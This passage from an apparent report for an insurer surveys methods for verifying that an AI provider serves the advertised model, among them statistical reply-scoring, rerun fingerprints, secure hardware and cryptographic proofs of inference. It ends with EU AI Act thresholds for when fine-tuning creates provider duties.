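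Trained classifiers gave mixed results. Cai and colleagues' classifiers could not tell Llama 3 70B's chat replies from those of its 8-bit copy, with accuracies between 50% and 52%. On Gao and colleagues' data, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) separated a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from its 8-bit copy almost perfectly, but failed to do the same for the 8-billion-parameter version. The results seem to depend on the model and the prompts, so before relying on its own test, an insurer should try it on a known substitute.

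Honest providers also differ in temperature, repetition penalties and default system prompts, and often don't document these settings. A test that allows for all this variation has less power to detect substitution. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) calibrated the equality test and a newer alternative this way, and with 200 requests neither could detect a provider that substituted 10% of replies.

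Its own method scores each reply with the public weights of the advertised model:

z = (surprise of the reply − expected surprise) / standard deviation

A token's surprise is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to it. If a reply's total surprise is 45, and the model's own replies average 30 with a standard deviation of 4, the reply's z-score is (45 − 30)/4 = 3.75. The auditor first chooses the temperature at which the z-scores average about zero, which accounts for differences that affect every reply, then counts the replies with z above 3 and compares that count with the counts from many legitimate configurations.

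The method's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 services that appeared honest. With 200 requests, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it never detected 10% substitution.

A substitute that handles only 5% of the claims can use up the insurer's entire limit of one promise per 10,000 replies if it promises payment in 0.2% of its own replies. At a 5% substitution rate, the method's power ranged from 0% to 96%, depending on the substitute.

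### Rerunning the computation

An insurer that rents computing power to run an open model can check the calculation by running the same weights itself or having an auditor do so. The rerun is faster than the original because the model can process a finished reply all at once instead of writing it token by token. Rounding can change the results, so a useful check has to tolerate small differences. When Cai and colleagues compared greedy replies from several services with those from their own copies of two models, none matched exactly across 100 prompts.

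In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves the 128 largest activations in the last layer for every 32 new tokens, as a 258-byte fingerprint. The auditor recalculates these values and counts how many differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its order of magnitude. Across different processors and software, at most 28 of the 128 differed. Changing the system prompt altered at least 67, and changing the model altered at least 125, so a threshold of 38 told changed systems from unchanged ones in every case.

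The margin was small for 8-bit calculations, and the researchers expect minor prompt changes and slight fine-tuning to be harder to detect. A missing tone adapter might therefore go undetected. A provider could also generate the reply with a cheaper model, then run the advertised model over it to produce a valid fingerprint.

Karvonen and colleagues close that gap by checking the choice of tokens. Many programs sample by adding random noise to each logit and taking the highest total:

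token = the i with the largest sᵢ + T × gᵢ

T is the temperature and gᵢ is the noise, which a random seed fixes. An auditor with the same seed can calculate the same noise and should nearly always get the same token. In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched. When the tokens differ, the score is the gap between the two tokens' totals. For example, if the auditor's totals are 5.0 for "covered" and 4.9 for "included", and the provider wrote "included", the gap is 0.1, which rounding could explain. A gap of 3 would be suspicious, especially if similar gaps kept appearing.

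These scores, averaged over 300 tokens, separated 4-bit copies from the original almost perfectly. Detecting 8-bit storage of the model's attention data usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A second version compares compressed activations and needed only two tokens to detect a 4-bit copy. When the auditor allowed for two types of processor, the average score couldn't distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on one Qwen3 model, even with 10,000 tokens. A few thousand tokens were enough when the hardware and software matched.

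At a temperature of zero there is no sampling noise, so an auditor can check a public service without knowing its seed. Karvonen and colleagues tested five services running Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. Two came close to their advertised precision. The other three diverged more, and two of those used an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence. An insurer would still want to know about such a difference, since its tests used a particular template. A dishonest provider could behave properly only at temperature zero. The researchers did not test constrained decoding. The claims assistant uses it, so an auditor would have to apply the same mask during the rerun.

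Another check uses secure hardware, in which the processor runs the model in a protected area and signs a statement of which software and weights it loaded. In Cai and colleagues' test, running the model this way reduced throughput by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. The check requires the insurer to trust the chip's manufacturer and the provider to offer the service.

### The cost of cryptographic proofs

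A cryptographic proof would let the insurer check a closed model without seeing its weights. The provider publishes a commitment, which is a code tied to one specific set of weights, and attaches to each reply a proof that the committed model produced it. If the commitment is the same during testing and deployment, the weights are the same too.

These proofs have become much faster to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for one run of Llama 2 7B with zkLLM, a system from 2024. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) produces a proof for a 4,096-token request to the much larger Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. The proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but it costs only 6.4 cents. Proving all 100,000 of the insurer's yearly claims at that length would cost about $6,400.

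Sable suits only open models, because its proofs gradually leak the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which keeps the weights hidden. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. Solberg notes that a FlashProve proof checks one token by default and doesn't check random sampling, so it wouldn't yet cover a whole letter written at an ordinary temperature.

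Both systems prove the computations of a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, which avoids the rounding problem but changes the model. Sable's most likely next token matched that of the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B at 86.3% of positions in Wikipedia text. The whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on general knowledge and school maths. The insurer would still have to test the whole-number version, and the provider would have to serve it.

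In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes proving random samples of the ordinary calculation instead. The commitment would also cover hidden prompts, the sampling rule and the format mask. But at the default settings, a provider could skip almost half the computation or replace almost half the tokens without failing the check.

### When a modified model brings new legal duties

Fine-tuning a model can also change who is legally responsible for it. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as documenting how the models work. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on these duties only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. The law firm CMS, in *General-purpose AI models*, describes this threshold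 as a rule of thumb for whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

According to the law firm Freshfields, if the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ arithmetic operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models that pose systemic risks. Full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model for three passes on 5,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each would take the insurer about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, at roughly six per parameter for each token. The lower threshold is about 23,000 times that, and LoRA needs even less computation. An adapter for the claims assistant would therefore not make the insurer the provider of a general-purpose model, though other parts of the Act may still apply to the assistant.
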